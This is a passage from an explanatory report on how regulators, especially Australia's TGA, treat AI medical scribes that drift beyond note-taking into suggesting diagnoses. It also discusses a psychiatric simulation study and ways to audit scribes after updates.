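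Certificates can also change quickly. Tandem Health, which argued in 2025 that its scribe belonged in the EU's class I, obtained a class IIa certificate for it on 21 May 2026, according to iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026* (2026). Tortus obtained the British equivalent a month later. A higher certificate gives an outside body a say in later changes to what the product does, but it does not confine the product to note-taking.

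### Australia's review of twelve scribes

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), published a report on medical software in July 2025, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*, and has looked at the products themselves. Most AI scribes did not yet suggest diagnoses or treatments, but the TGA found that companies supplying those that did were potentially breaking the law, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), adds that some people used AI products inappropriately because they misunderstood the intended purpose or had been misinformed about it.

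The TGA then reviewed scribes. It sent a voluntary survey to the roughly 100 suppliers it had identified, and 40 answered. It also examined the 12 most widely used products, including those of Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that eight of the products had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) adds that none of the suppliers had registered its software as a device and that they relied on disclaimers instead. This claim is less certain than the product counts because it comes from a blog on medical AI written by a doctor.

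The review is the strongest evidence that scribes do more than take notes, although popular products may have more functions than others, and some of those functions may get little use. The companies did not necessarily act in bad faith. The TGA noted that many products began as tools for transcription and administration, and that some suppliers may not have considered the device rules.

A supplier that neither removes a therapeutic function nor registers the scribe must qualify for the exemption for decision support, which has several conditions:

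- The software's only purpose is to give a health professional a recommendation about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It does not replace the professional's judgment.
- It does not analyse information from another medical device.
- It displays how it arrived at the recommendation.

An exempt scribe stays off the register but is still a medical device. Its supplier must notify the TGA and be able to show that the product meets the legal principles for safety and performance. A scribe that suggested angina from the conversation alone might qualify for the exemption, provided it displayed its reasons. If it also analysed the patient's ECG, it would not qualify, because the tracing comes from another device. This is an odd result for the patient, since the ECG version has better evidence to work from, although its mistakes are also harder for a GP to spot.

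Australian bodies have not settled how to treat a scribe that makes an unintended suggestion. The UK regulator, the MHRA, says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. But the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns clinicians that a scribe may need registration if it suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned, even if the software was not intended to do so. Applied strictly, this would cover almost any scribe built on a language model, because nearly all of them sometimes invent content.

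The TGA has described the boundary loosely too. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a set of slides from July 2026, lists "analysis and interpretation of clinical conversation" among the features that make a scribe a device, but classes summarising as a feature that does not. Summarising a conversation requires some interpretation, because the scribe has to choose what to keep. The TGA presumably means interpretation that produces a new clinical conclusion, as its written guidance puts it.

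Harradine tells manufacturers to monitor their products continuously for functions that might meet the definition of a device. The TGA prefers to seek voluntary compliance first, but its powers include warning letters, fines, injunctions and criminal prosecution. In deciding how strongly to enforce the rules, it considers the severity of harm, the number of people affected, the public interest and the supplier's record.

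In August 2026 the TGA's Tracey Duffy told a conference in Sydney that the review had "moved into compliance action" against companies whose scribes operated as devices without approval. *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that the problems she listed included scope creep, AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and weak monitoring after sale. She named no company or penalty, and said action could follow over the next 12 months. She did not want new legislation, and she thought it too early to make approval easier because the systems for feeding problems back to developers were not in place.

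### A reminder that psychiatrists liked

Removing every function beyond note-taking would remove some useful ones. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai held consultations with trained actors, first writing their own notes and then using a scribe. They then discussed the experience in a focus group.

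The scribe's draft followed a psychiatric template and marked the topics nobody had discussed. One psychiatrist noticed that it listed forensic history (past offences or dealings with the courts) as not assessed, and thought this could help in real practice. Participants also said such a flag could be valuable for risk assessment, which covers the danger of suicide or violence. Bokhari and colleagues call this function a possible safety net.

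Checking a note for missing content can catch omissions that comparing the note with its transcript cannot. If a psychiatrist never asks about suicidal thoughts, the question will be missing from both the note and the transcript, so the two will match. Identifying the gap requires a judgment about what belongs in a psychiatric assessment, and that judgment is clinical, whether it comes from a language model or from the colleague who wrote the template.

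It is also safer for an AI scribe to mark a gap in a note than to fill it. *Ambient AI Tools* gives an example of a toddler's check-up in which the doctor mentioned walking, speech, sleep and food. The scribe's template had a heading for a physical examination, so the draft described clear ears, a normal throat and a soft abdomen, though the doctor had examined none of them. "Not assessed" would have been true, and might have prompted the doctor to look in the child's ears.

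The psychiatrists worried that AI summaries could anchor their reasoning, and one remarked that ten people with depression are ten different people. Bokhari and colleagues suggest that a summary could fix attention on the first impression it records and narrow the list of possible diagnoses. A list of gaps could have a similar effect, because a psychiatrist who has cleared every flag may feel that the assessment is complete, even though no template covers whatever is unusual about that patient.

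The same scribe also made mistakes, such as describing one patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. When a psychiatrist asked whether a patient could hear any voices, the draft recorded that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the rewording, but Bokhari and colleagues point out that such wording can imply a more specific assessment than the one that took place.

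This was a small study in a quiet simulation centre, with psychiatrists who had never used a scribe. They always used the scribe second, when the cases were more familiar. Nobody counted the flags or checked whether they led anyone to ask a missed question, so the study is evidence that psychiatrists valued the reminders but not that patients were safer.

One of the actors was entirely comfortable with AI for documentation but wanted to know how far a doctor relied on it for diagnosis and medication. This distinction matters for consent because if a clinic asks patients to agree to note-taking and an update then adds suggested diagnoses, their agreement no longer describes what the software does. The TGA advises patients to ask whether a scribe makes any recommendations about their care, but a doctor can answer correctly only if she knows about the update.

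### Ways to hold a product to its purpose

The most direct control is to block the output, which regulators prefer to a warning. A company can easily remove a button that suggests diagnoses, but a language model can also put a diagnosis into an ordinary summary. To prevent that, the company would need a filter that compares each draft with the transcript and removes conclusions nobody voiced. Tests by Fox and colleagues give this idea some indirect support, because automated checkers were fairly good at telling a clean note from one with added content. But the tests compared pairs of notes and did not try a filter in a clinic. A strict filter might also delete the "not assessed" flags, since nobody says those aloud.

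Notifying buyers of updates takes less effort, and most other controls depend on it. The researchers in Wisconsin received no notice from their supplier. The TGA tells clinicians to consider regularly whether updates have added functions that change a product's purpose, which is hard for a GP to do if the supplier has not told her what changed. Notices are most useful when an update adds a button, and less useful when the company replaces the underlying model, because then the buttons stay the same and only the text they produce changes. No published study appears to have tested whether notices change what buyers do.

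Australia already requires approval when a new function turns a scribe into a medical device, and its review is the best available evidence on how such a rule works. The results are discouraging, because eight of the 12 leading products had functions that probably needed approval or an exemption. The rule had not prevented this, and the regulator discovered it by examining the products. The rule may work better now that suppliers expect enforcement. It could also work better where an outside body already reviews significant changes, as one does for Tortus, but nobody has compared certified and uncertified scribes to see which move further beyond note-taking. Requiring approval for every update would be a mistake, since it would delay corrections to known errors as well as new functions.

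Local audit has the most evidence, though only as a way of finding problems. The studies that compared drafts with conversations show that auditors can detect invented diagnoses and treatments, and the Wisconsin team's fortnightly checks show that a health system can monitor a live product. Neither shows that audits stop suppliers from adding functions. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care recommends regular local reviews, reports to the developer when quality declines, and labels on records that AI helped write. It also acknowledges that scribes generally lack rigorous evidence of safety and performance.

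An audit for drift could replay the same scripted consultations after each update. Some scripts should point to an obvious diagnosis that nobody names, as the knee consultation does. If the old version wrote "chest tightness, cause not known" and the new one writes "probable angina", the software has started to diagnose, even if the release notes don't mention the change. Each script would need several runs, because a scribe can produce different summaries from the same conversation.

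The sample would also have to be large. If a scribe added a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned to one note in a hundred, an audit of 50 independent notes would have about a 60% chance of finding none. Auditors would need about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A hospital could check that many after a major update, but a practice with three GPs could not. A regional health body could instead run one set of tests for every practice that used the product.
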